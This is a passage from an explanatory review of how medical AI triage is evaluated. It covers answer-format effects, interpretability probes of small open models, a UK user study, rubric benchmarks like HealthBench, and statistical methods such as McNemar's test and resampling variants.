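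The Mount Sinai team does not appear to have published a reply to the replication. It plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health, and its January figures may be out of date because OpenAI has had most of a year to change the product. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer general models on respiratory cases. Under-triage of high-risk cases was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1, with 50 answers from each. The researchers accepted some neighbouring urgency levels as correct and counted answers without a clear recommendation separately. They also used different cases from the Mount Sinai team, so the lower rates don't show that models have improved since January.

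## Where in the model the format takes effect

In the dispute over ChatGPT Health, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that six large models could score differently on the same cases depending on whether they answered with a letter or in free text. The answers alone can't show why. The option list may change how a model represents the case. For example, if a man with a blood clot has recently had a knee operation, the model may give the operation less weight when it sees the options. Alternatively, the model may represent the case the same way in both formats, and the format may affect only how it turns that representation into a letter or a sentence, in which case a wrong letter would be poor evidence that the model had missed the clot.

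Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, call these the representation-shift and output-mapping hypotheses. They compared the two by examining the internals of three small open models. Their evidence favours output mapping, but their design had little chance of detecting a representation shift.

### Activations, probes and features

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token and revises the list in each layer. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model in the study, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. The activations at the last token of the prompt produce the first token of the answer, so they determine whether a model that must answer with a single letter gives A, B, C or D.

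A linear probe tests whether the model's activations contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a case is an emergency. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on cases with known labels and test the probe on other cases. If the probe can pick out the emergencies, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, although the model may not use it.

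A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The one for Gemma 3 4B has 16,384 features, of which about 57 are active at a typical token in the layer studied. Many respond to something recognisable. For example, one is strongly active in phrases like "white blood cell count", and another on the word "next" in the option about seeing a doctor in the next few weeks.

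### Opposite effects in small and larger models

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the 60 triage vignettes from the ChatGPT Health dispute, with the same four options. They gave each model every case twice in identical wording, once followed by the option list and a requirement to answer with a letter, and once without either. Two language models graded the free-text answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both marked it correct.

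| Model | Patient's wording: letter, free text | Original wording: letter, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0%, 71.7% | 58.3%, 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7%, 71.7% | 81.7%, 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0%, 68.3% | 75.0%, 70.0% |

Free text helped the smallest model and hurt the other two. With the patient's wording, the differences for the Gemma models are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for Qwen could easily be. None of the differences with the original wording is statistically significant on its own.

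The small model's gain in free text came almost entirely from correcting one kind of error. It answered 14 cases correctly only in free text. In 13 of them, when it had to give a letter, it had chosen B, an appointment in the coming weeks. In free text it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the gold label accepted. Its under-triage fell from 20 cases to 5, so the forced letter had made it look less safe. However, it missed the clearest emergencies, all four asthma and DKA vignettes, in both formats.

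Gemma 3 12B got six cases right only when it answered with a letter. In five of them, its free-text advice was one level too high or too low. It also gave four conditional answers, such as different advice for different blood pressure readings. Fraile Navarro and colleagues write that all four were scored as correct and so didn't contribute to the gap. Their list contradicts this for one patient, whose answer the judges scored as B when only C or D was acceptable. That would widen the gap by one case.

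### Twenty-three reorderings

The small model's many incorrect B answers might only reflect a bias toward the letter B. To test this, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 60 cases in the other 23 possible orders of the four answer options, for 1,380 answers per model. They then counted how often each model kept its original letter and how often it kept its original recommendation.

| Model | Accuracy: original order, reordered | Kept the same letter | Kept the same recommendation |
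|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0%, 69.8% | 22.4% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7%, 76.3% | 20.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0%, 75.4% | 23.3% | 82.6% |

All three models showed a content preference, meaning they tended to choose the same recommendation wherever it appeared in the list, rather than the same letter. A model that always followed the recommendation would still choose its original letter in 5 of the 23 arrangements (21.7%), and all three models were close to that figure.

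A content preference alone can't explain the small model's errors either. If the model had simply favoured sending those patients to a doctor in the coming weeks, it would have done so in every arrangement, and its accuracy would have stayed at 55%. Instead, accuracy rose to 69.8%, statistically indistinguishable from the 71.7% in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues infer that content and layout interact. The model tends toward a doctor within 24–48 hours, but the original layout somehow shifts its answer to the neighbouring letter.

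This explanation fits the numbers, but the test may rule out a preference for the letter B more firmly than a preference for second place in the list. The paper describes changing the letters beside the option texts while leaving the texts unchanged. If the texts also stayed in the same order, a model that favoured second place would appear to favour a recommendation, for the reason given in the section on order and lettering.

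The improved accuracy also overstates the small model's ability, because always answering "within 24–48 hours" would score 63%. Reordering the options removed a penalty for moderately urgent patients but left Gemma 3 4B almost never choosing the emergency department. It did so in only 2 of its 1,380 answers, although that was an acceptable choice for 28 of the 60 vignettes.

For the two larger models, letter answers were still 5 to 7 points ahead of free-text answers after reordering, so the layout can't account for the whole gap between the two formats.

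### Urgency in the activations

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether the models' activations distinguish urgent cases. They trained probes to recognise the 28 vignettes for which the emergency department was an acceptable answer, first using activations from the case text and then using those from the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random one of these 28 cases above a random one of the other 32, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

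| Model | Case text: letter format, free text | Where the answer begins: letter format, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.87, 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.84, 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.49 |

Urgency was easy to read from the case text but harder to read at the start of the answer. The decline was clear for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen, but could be due to chance for Gemma 3 4B.

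The decline was about as large in free text as in the letter format, so the option list can't have caused it, and the decline alone can't explain why the two formats give different answers. Qwen's result also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information it needs. The probe did no better than guessing at the point where Qwen's answer begins, yet Qwen chose an acceptable letter in 75% of cases. It must have used information that the probe did not detect there, perhaps by attending to the case text in its last few layers.

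The near-perfect scores for the case text probably overstate how well the models represented urgency. The researchers tested the probes on each vignette after training them on the other 59, which included the other version of the same scenario, with the same gold label. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting DKA, for example, rather than urgency in general. Leaving out both versions together would be a fairer test.

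Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a similar pattern in the autoencoder features. They picked three features per model that respond to medical text. These features were active while the model processed the case, but in all 60 cases they were completely inactive at the token where the model chooses the answer letter. In the two Gemma models, features most active on the option list or the instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured direct influence on the letters.

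In Gemma 3 4B, the probe could still read urgency quite well from the token where all three medical features were inactive, so their inactivity does not show that the medical content had disappeared by then. A feature that responds to words like "blood" would not necessarily be active on the full stop at the end of an instruction, and none of the medical features was among the 20 most active at the end of the free-text prompts either.

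The researchers also used a tool that describes Gemma 3 12B's activations in words. At the end of the case, the descriptions were mainly about medicine for all 60 vignettes. At the token where the model chooses the letter, they were mainly about the quiz format, with medicine as a secondary topic. The researchers had no matching descriptions for the point where a free-text answer begins, so these results show what the option list adds but not what free text preserves.

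### Why the case text had to look the same

These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token can depend only on the text up to that point. The option list came after the case, so the activations throughout the case had to be the same in both formats, apart from rounding.

The matching probe scores for the case text are thus a product of the design and can't count against representation shift. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that some similarity is guaranteed, and they ran several checks on their results for the medical features:

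- They compared the medical features with random features of similar strength. Over the whole prompt, the random ones differed much more between formats.
- When they counted only the tokens of the case, both kinds of feature were practically identical in the two formats, so the differences arose outside it.
- The medical features reached their peak inside the case text at least 98% of the time, while the random ones tended to peak on the option list.
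- The contrast survived 1,000 new draws of random features. In Gemma 3 4B, it also survived when the draw included only features active in at least a quarter of the prompts.

The checks show that the chosen features track medical content and that the measured differences begin with the option list. In Gemma 3 12B, this holds only for the later layers. Halfway through the model, the medical features changed more between formats than the random ones did, apparently because they also responded to medical words in the options. The checks can't show whether a model would represent the case differently if the options came first, as they would in software that lists its urgency levels before the patient's message.

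One experiment with Gemma 3 4B did move the format instructions to the start of the prompt. It used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict which cases would switch between right and wrong when the format changed. With the instructions in their usual place, these predictions were moderately good, at about 0.77 for the change from letter to free text. Moving the instructions improved the predictions slightly for that change but made them worse for a change in the wording of the case. The position of the instructions evidently affects the model's internal state, but the paper reports neither accuracy nor urgency probes for this arrangement, which are needed to test properly for representation shift.

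The current version of the paper makes more cautious claims than an earlier one, titled *Internal Representation, Not Clinical Knowledge*, and leaves open whether other clinical representations differ between the formats.

### From the chosen option to its letter

Research outside medicine provides better evidence that models map an answer to a letter in a separate step. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B on school science questions and a simple colour task. Immediately after the last option, a probe could identify which option the model would choose, but the letter could be identified only close to the answer.

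To separate the option from its letter, they reassigned the letters without moving the options. A probe for the new letter then failed right after the list and succeeded near the answer, while a probe for the chosen option succeeded right after the list and failed near the answer. The models apparently selected an option first and retrieved its letter afterwards. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had found a similar separation in Chinchilla, an older and much larger model, where some components attend to the text of the right option and others to its letter.

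The small Gemma model could have gone wrong in a separate lookup step, but nobody has shown that it did. Running Wong and colleagues' probe on the 13 cases with a mistaken B would help locate the error. If "within 24–48 hours" ranked highest by the end of the option list, the error would lie in the lookup. If "in the coming weeks" already ranked highest by then, the option list would have changed the recommendation itself.

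Probes show where information can be read in a model, but researchers have to change something inside the model to show that it causes an answer. In Gemma 3 4B, Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the three features most closely tied to the option list and, separately, subtracted the average difference between the two formats from the activations. At most 2 of the 60 answer letters changed, both from C to B in cases where either was acceptable. Both interventions were weak, so this result doesn't rule out that these features matter. The first removed about 0.4% of the activations' size at a typical token, and the second altered them by less than 7% at its strongest.

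They plan to use activation patching next, which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) had already applied to non-medical questions. The method runs a model on two versions of a question with the right answer under different letters, then copies the activations at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B, a small open model, copying a single layer about three quarters of the way through was enough to switch the answer letter. The same experiment on the triage cases could show whether the activations at the last token cause the difference between formats.

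None of this explains why free text lowered the scores of the two larger models. The loss may occur while a model is writing. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models' knowledge of myths. Probes found the right answer 79% of the time, but the models chose it from ten options 67% of the time and produced it unprompted only 26%. Strict judging could also lower free-text scores in triage, as it did with "be seen today".

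### Information that does not reach the answer

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used free-text answers instead of lettered options to test whether a model's activations can reveal a danger that its answer fails to mention. Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient messages, 144 of which physicians had labelled as hazards. It flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%), while a probe of its activations separated hazards from harmless messages with a score of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

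The 53-point figure overstates the gap because it compares two different measures. The 0.982 is a ranking score like those in the probe table above, and the 45.1% is the share of hazards caught. The probe classified 96% of the messages correctly and the model 70%, so the gap in accuracy is 26 points.

The scoring program also made the model look worse, because it searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the measured share of hazards caught rose to 72.9%. Another 21 hazards were privacy concerns, and a sensible reply to those need not mention urgent care.

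The probe also had an advantage over the model because it was trained on the physicians' hazard labels and could exploit the way the messages were collected. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A program that only recognised who had written a message would score about 0.83. The probe scored higher, but it already reached 0.96 in the model's first layer, before much processing could have taken place, so vocabulary and style may account for much of its success.

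Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' activations. They tested four methods, three on Qwen 2.5 7B and the fourth on Steerling-8B, a model built around named medical concepts that researchers can switch on and off. The table gives the best result they highlight for each method.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
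| Switching off hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthening hazard features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing layer 22 toward its average state for caught hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same at layer 23, with twice the force | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Switching off random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected even more misses (26 of 85), so the first result reflects a general disturbance of the model. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change in the second row, which would explain its zeros. But the change may never have taken effect, and they report no check of this. The last method did help, but the faulty scoring program also counted these corrections, and some may only be switches from one phrase to another.

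A fairer comparison on the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, found no such gap in medicine. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) measured both a probe and the model's own answers by accuracy. The probe beat the model by 21.3 points on questions about popular misconceptions, but did 0.3 points worse on yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. The medical research questions don't test triage, so Basu and colleagues may still have found a real gap. They could check by training and testing their probe on the 200 physician-written messages alone and having clinicians read the model's replies.

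## Checking multiple-choice results against use by real people

Exam scores, free-text scores and probes all come from a model working alone on prepared text. In real use, a man with a sore calf has to decide what to tell the model, interpret its reply and choose whether to see a doctor. Only a study with people can measure how much goes wrong in these steps.

### Ten scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

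Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested LLMs with members of the public in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors helped write ten scenarios about problems such as gallstones, pneumonia and kidney stones, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. The five levels were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

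The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of the five levels and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers. The named conditions counted as right if at least one was on the doctors' list.

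The models also answered both questions alone, 600 times each, with the full scenario in front of them.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: right level of care | With people: a relevant condition came up in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies that at most about 48% of its answers named one. All four groups tended to choose too little care.

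The forced choice can't explain the gap in the level of care, because people and models chose from the same five levels. Part of the problem was missing information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message left out facts the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

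More was lost after the model had made a good suggestion. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the chats but in fewer than 35% of the final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per chat, of which 34% were right. People listed 1.3 in their final answers, of which 39% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. The scoring exaggerates this loss somewhat, since a longer list has more chances of containing a match. List length doesn't affect the scoring for level of care, where accuracy fell less from the models' average of 56.3% when tested alone. For Llama 3, that fall could have been due to chance.

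Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared scores for all 30 combinations of model and scenario. The exam score was higher than people's success rate at naming conditions in all 30 combinations, and at choosing the level of care in 26. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam while the people using it scored below 20%. Exam scores hardly correlated with people's results, but this is weaker evidence because some scenarios had only 6 or 10 matching questions, so those scores could easily be 25 points off.

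Simulated patients did not predict real people's results well either. When GPT-4o played the patient in 300 chats, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, better than people on both counts. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care, whereas real people varied. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 or 3 points higher on the level of care and no higher on naming conditions. These results are a reason for caution about the simulated consultations described earlier.

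The participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study of 13,917 people in which models that conducted a systematic symptom interview diagnosed more accurately than models that let the user lead. Better questions would reduce the first loss but not necessarily the second, because a better list of diagnoses only helps a patient who acts on it.

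### Marking replies with a rubric

Many developers test free-text advice without recruiting patients. They collect conversations, have the model write the next reply, and grade it against a rubric, a list of things a reply should or should not contain. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to Warner and colleagues, it has 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a reply meets each one.

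Every criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula:

score for one reply = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

The overall score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative. Here is an invented rubric for the calf message, applied to two replies.

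| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to have a doctor examine the leg today | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Says that a blood clot is possible | 6 | Met | Not met |
| Tells him to call an ambulance if he becomes breathless | 5 | Met | Met |
| Asks whether he has had a clot before | 4 | Not met | Not met |
| Says that the cause is a pulled muscle | −8 | Not met | Met |

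Reply 1 scores 21/25, or 84%, and reply 2 scores (5 − 8)/25, or −12%. The rubric gives credit for warning him about breathlessness and for asking about earlier clots. An answer of "C" could not show whether the model had done either. The rubric also handles conditional advice better than a four-point scale.

Because points are added up, a reply that met every positive criterion but also blamed a muscle would still score 17/25, or 68%, although the man might read only the sentence blaming the muscle. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, avoids this by giving the lowest mark to any reply with a defined critical failure, whatever else it gets right.

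A rubric can also separate models that have similar exam scores. OpenAI reports 32.0% on HealthBench for GPT-4o, one of the models in the British study, and 67.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. But a low score often means a reply was incomplete, not necessarily dangerous. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a subset limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated.

OpenAI released two related tests in 2026. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, and *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models, notes that the test adjusts scores for reply length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for OpenAI's product and 43.7 for physicians, and points out that OpenAI built the test. The second test covers mental health conversations, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says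 that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop it. Nobody has to act on the replies in a rubric test, so this kind of test can't detect the loss that occurred when people failed to pick out a model's good suggestions.

### Disputed verdicts and missing criteria

Physicians often disagree about whether a model's reply meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. When several physicians checked the same reply against the same criterion, they disagreed 22.5% of the time overall and 25.8% of the time on emergency referrals. Differences in physicians' strictness explained hardly any of this. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-written cases should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little,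 because these flaws explained only about 3% of the variation.

Disagreements between physicians can change a score considerably. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians' scores for the same reply differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points. The project also tried nine model judges, and all of them graded the replies more harshly than the physicians did in their agreed verdicts.

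As a judge, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 verdicts, although all the replies came from one model. *Health-SCORE* (2026) repeated its HealthBench marking with o3 instead of GPT-4.1 and got nearly the same scores. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one judge, but both judges could share an error. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics for clarity made model judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

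Even a perfect judge can't penalize an error that the rubric's criteria don't cover. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one medical error into each of a set of replies, then compared the rubric scores before and after. Clinical reviewers judged that about 80% of the errors they checked could change a diagnosis or treatment. Yet most often the score didn't change, and some replies scored higher with the error. The researchers measured how often the original reply scored higher, counting ties as half. A rubric that couldn't distinguish the two versions would get 0.5, and one that always favored the original would get 1. HealthBench, which has 11 criteria per case, got 0.599, while HealthBench Professional, which has about 2, got close to 0.5.

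Rubrics often covered under-triage and wrong treatments, which physicians expect, but rarely covered wrong doses. If reply 1 had also told the man to massage his calf firmly, which could dislodge a clot, it would still have scored 84%. Farrow and colleagues checked each claim against web searches. These checks exposed most of the errors the rubrics had missed, but they also flagged claims in 55% of the original replies, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

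In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a judge's scores correlated more strongly with physicians' scores when the judge used a rubric (0.54) than when it gave an overall impression (0.26).

### Should anyone still use exam questions?

Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite a 2025 *NEJM AI* editorial by Raji, Daneshjou and Alsentzer titled *It's time to bench the medical exam benchmark*. Sivanathan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that exam scores are no evidence that a model can safely triage patients without a clinician. An exam question supplies the decisive facts, but a patient with a headache may not think to mention that the pain reached its peak within seconds, a sign of bleeding around the brain. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which a model deferred its decision in 5.2% of cases with a full history and in only 13.8% when it had a fifth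 of the information. They also object that exam scores count all errors equally.

This is a strong argument against relying on exam scores alone, but Sivanathan and colleagues overstate it by writing that a licensing score "points the wrong way". They present no evidence that models with higher exam scores triage worse. They also attribute the British results mainly to the models' failure to ask for missing details, but more accuracy was lost after a relevant condition had already been mentioned.

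In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji*, the physician Sumant Ranji calls performance in real-world triage the "litmus test" and advises patients not to use public models for diagnosis or triage. The British study supports his advice better for diagnosis than for triage, because people with and without a model did about equally well at triage.

The case for multiple choice is mostly practical. A program can easily mark a letter answer, and repeating the marking gives the same result. Marking one model on all of HealthBench takes nearly 50,000 verdicts, and changing the judge can shift the scores, which makes it harder to compare results between years. Even Bean and colleagues had people pick their final decision from a fixed list, because it left no doubt about what each person had chosen.

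Being able to compare scores over time is less useful once the leading models all score near the maximum. *InclusionMed* dropped three sets of medical knowledge questions for this reason. It also dropped HealthBench, whose scores did not separate eight models well enough, so rubric tests can also become less useful for comparing models.

Testing with people may also be cheaper than developers assume. The British study paid its participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in eight weeks. The doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more, but a company with millions of users could easily afford it. Multiple choice remains useful for spotting a sudden drop in scores between two versions of a model and for finding which detail changes an answer, but a high score alone should not persuade a hospital to let patients rely on the model.

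### One set of cases in several formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues, whose replication of the ChatGPT Health test gave different error rates in different formats, make five recommendations:

- Use matched letter and free-text versions, and report how much the wording and the format change the result.
- Test the answer scaffold separately from the content of the case.
- Report how often the judges disagree and in which direction the model errs.
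- Treat cases with only symptoms and cases with measurements as different kinds of case.
- Let the model ask questions, with scripted answers, before scoring its advice.

Sivanathan and colleagues add that testers should deliberately withhold information, give missed emergencies more weight while still counting over-triage, and check that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones. A test that combines these ideas with the experiments in earlier sections could work like this:

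1. Write cases about different patients, and have several clinicians label each one independently.
2. Give the model every case with a forced letter and in free text, with the same wording otherwise. Run each version twice to find out how often the answer changes by itself.
3. Repeat the letter version in four rotations, so that every recommendation appears once in every place.
4. Make a copy of each case without the right option, add "None of the above", and have a clinician confirm that no remaining option is acceptable. Report these results separately.
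5. Give the model only the patient's opening message and let it ask questions. Write the patient's answers beforehand, including "I don't know", and score the final recommendation.
6. Have two judges mark the free-text answers and clinicians check a sample. Also ask the model to convert each of its own answers into a letter.
7. Give some of the cases to members of the public, with and without the model.

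Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the scripted dialogue the most important experiment missing from this field, including their own work. A script avoids the need for a simulated patient, who might invent symptoms. But someone still has to match each question to a prepared answer, and the script may lack an answer to a good question its writers didn't expect.

### An invented result with 200 cases

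Suppose a tester runs the letter and free-text versions of 200 cases, each about a different patient. Each case has one right answer, and there are 50 cases at each of four levels of urgency. The table shows how the two results combine.

| Letter version | Free text: right | Free text: under-triage | Free text: over-triage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 146 | 17 | 1 | 164 |
| Under-triage | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
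| Over-triage | 4 | 3 | 17 | 24 |
| Total | 152 | 30 | 18 | 200 |

The model's accuracy is 82% when it answers with a letter and 76% when it answers in free text. The tester can use McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The test uses only the cases that the model gets right in one format and wrong in the other. The model gets 18 cases right only with a letter (17 + 1) and 6 right only in free text (2 + 4).

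If the format made no difference, each of these 24 cases would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would be 2.3%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. A common approximation divides the squared difference by the sum, (18 − 6)²/(18 + 6) = 6.0, and gives a probability of 1.4%, but the exact figure of 2.3% is better with so few cases. The 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about 1 to 11 points.

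A test that ignored the pairing and treated 164 of 200 and 152 of 200 as results from different patients would give a probability of 14%, so the tester would probably miss the effect.

The more important change is in the kinds of error, which accuracy doesn't distinguish. When the model answers in free text instead of with a letter, under-triage rises from 12 (8%) to 30 (20%) of the 150 cases above the lowest level, the only ones where it is possible. Over-triage, which is possible only in the 150 cases below the highest level, falls from 24 (16%) to 18 (12%). McNemar's test can be applied to each kind of error. The model under-triages only in free text in 20 cases (17 + 3) and only with a letter in 2, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tests. For over-triage the counts are 1 and 7, with a probability of 7%, so that fall may be due to chance. The tester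 should decide in advance which comparison is the main one, because running several tests makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance.

As in the triage replication, these figures can't show whether the advice changed or the judge misread it, so in step 6 the model converts its own answers.

### Sixteen versions of one patient

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 200 cases describe only 100 patients, each once as a man and once as a woman, and the model treats both versions alike. The second versions add no evidence about other patients, so the 18 and 6 cases should be counted as 9 and 3 patients. The percentages stay the same, but the probability of such an uneven split by chance rises from 2.3% to 15%.

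Variants usually resemble each other without being identical. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases they are worth:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

*N* is the number of cases, *m* the number of variants per vignette, and *ρ* the correlation between variants in the result being tested, which here is the change from letter to free text. With 200 cases and 8 variants per vignette, the effective number of cases is 200 if *ρ* is 0, about 44 if it is 0.5, and 25 if it is 1.

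The answers in the triage replication are also not independent. When the models answered the same patient-style messages in both formats, 68 answers were right only when the model chose a letter and 22 only when it wrote free text. McNemar's test gave a p-value of about one in a million, but the test assumes independent pairs, and these came from six models that each saw the same 60 vignettes twice. One vignette, the diabetes case without laboratory results, accounts for 9 of the 68. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to correct for this dependence.

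One correction is to resample whole vignettes. From a set of 100, a program draws 100 at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once, and keeps all variants of each vignette drawn. It then calculates the difference between the formats. It repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Vignettes about the same illness should also be drawn together.

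Resampling can't make up for testing very few illnesses, such as the two behind the ChatGPT Health headline figure. Testers need many different emergencies. Even a model that missed none of 50 could still miss up to about 6% of such cases.
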